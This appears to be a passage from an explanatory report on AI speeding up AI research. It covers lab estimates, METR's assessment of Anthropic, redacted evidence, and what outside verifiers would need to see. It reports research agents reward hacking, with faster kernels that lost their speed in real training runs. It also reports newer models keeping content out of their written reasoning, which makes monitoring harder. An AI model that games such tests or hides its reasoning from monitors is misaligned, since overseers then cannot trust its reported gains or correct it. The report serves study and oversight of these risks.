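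Making agents more capable doesn't always make them less safe. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents' faster kernels lost their speed advantage in real training runs, which they count as reward hacking. The rate was 55% for the original agent and 32% for the final one, although the search never selected for a lower rate. With 38 cases, that is a fall from about 21 to 12, and some cases involved the same kernel, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers detected the change only because they ran a separate test, without which they would also have missed an increase.

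Developers can add safety tests to the evaluator, but a search can overfit to those as it can to any other score, so some tests have to stay outside the loop. When a loop changes a harness, people can read the resulting code. They can't read changes to the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) in the same way, so they have to rely more on tests.

### What the laboratories report

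At the leading AI companies, people and AI systems work together on the next model, so the available figures describe a mixture of human and automated research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may share blind spots with the models they rate. It also doesn't show how much faster the work went.

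In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if progress is getting harder and AI help keeps the pace steady, but Kavukcuoglu's remark is not a measurement.

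The most detailed outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

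METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. For example, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It also found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

The published evidence of acceleration is uncertain. METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is much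 clearer in Anthropic's unreleased models than in its public ones.

METR can't observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI over the same months, so it has to infer the cause. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress sped up on three of four measures and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. The arrival of reasoning models probably doesn't explain all of METR's result, because its baseline period already includes the first ones.

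Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and to state its main conclusions, but readers can't check how it reached them.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed on the speed-up, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic put it at "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees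 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many checks on research agents depend on reading what the model writes while it works. For example, in Anthropic's August study, the written reasoning showed that an agent knew its reruns relied only on chance. This kind of evidence is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

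Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. They are also better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when told to. According to 凤凰网, this is still difficult for them over very long texts, and the institute has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A research loop should therefore not rely on written reasoning as its only safeguard. The code, the experiment history and the agent's actions remain available even when the model leaves out its reasoning.

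### What an outside verifier would need to see

Someone outside the company can't answer these questions from a rising benchmark score. Each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the loop find a real gain? | Every candidate, including failures and reruns, and results on tasks that the verifier chose |
| Has it become better at improving? | Repeated searches by the old and new agents, with the same starting point, model and budget |
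| Did values or safeguards change? | Both versions of the system, safety tests that the search never used, and all changes to permissions and evaluators |
| Do reviewers catch faults? | The share of changes that people read, the faults that escaped them, and the results of tests with planted faults |
| How much does AI speed up the company? | Computing, staff and spending over time, and results from unreleased models |

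Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for companies to track. It is fairly easy to count researchers, record how the company divides its computing power and list what AI agents have permission to do. Recording attempts by AI systems to subvert controls takes more effort, and rechecking past work for errors that reviewers missed takes the most.

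Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret, because details of a better training method would help competitors and might speed up the whole field. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Auditors could see more than the public does.

Such arrangements work only if the verifier can insist on seeing the evidence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but the company dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that a verifier with a legal right of access wouldn't have to weigh.
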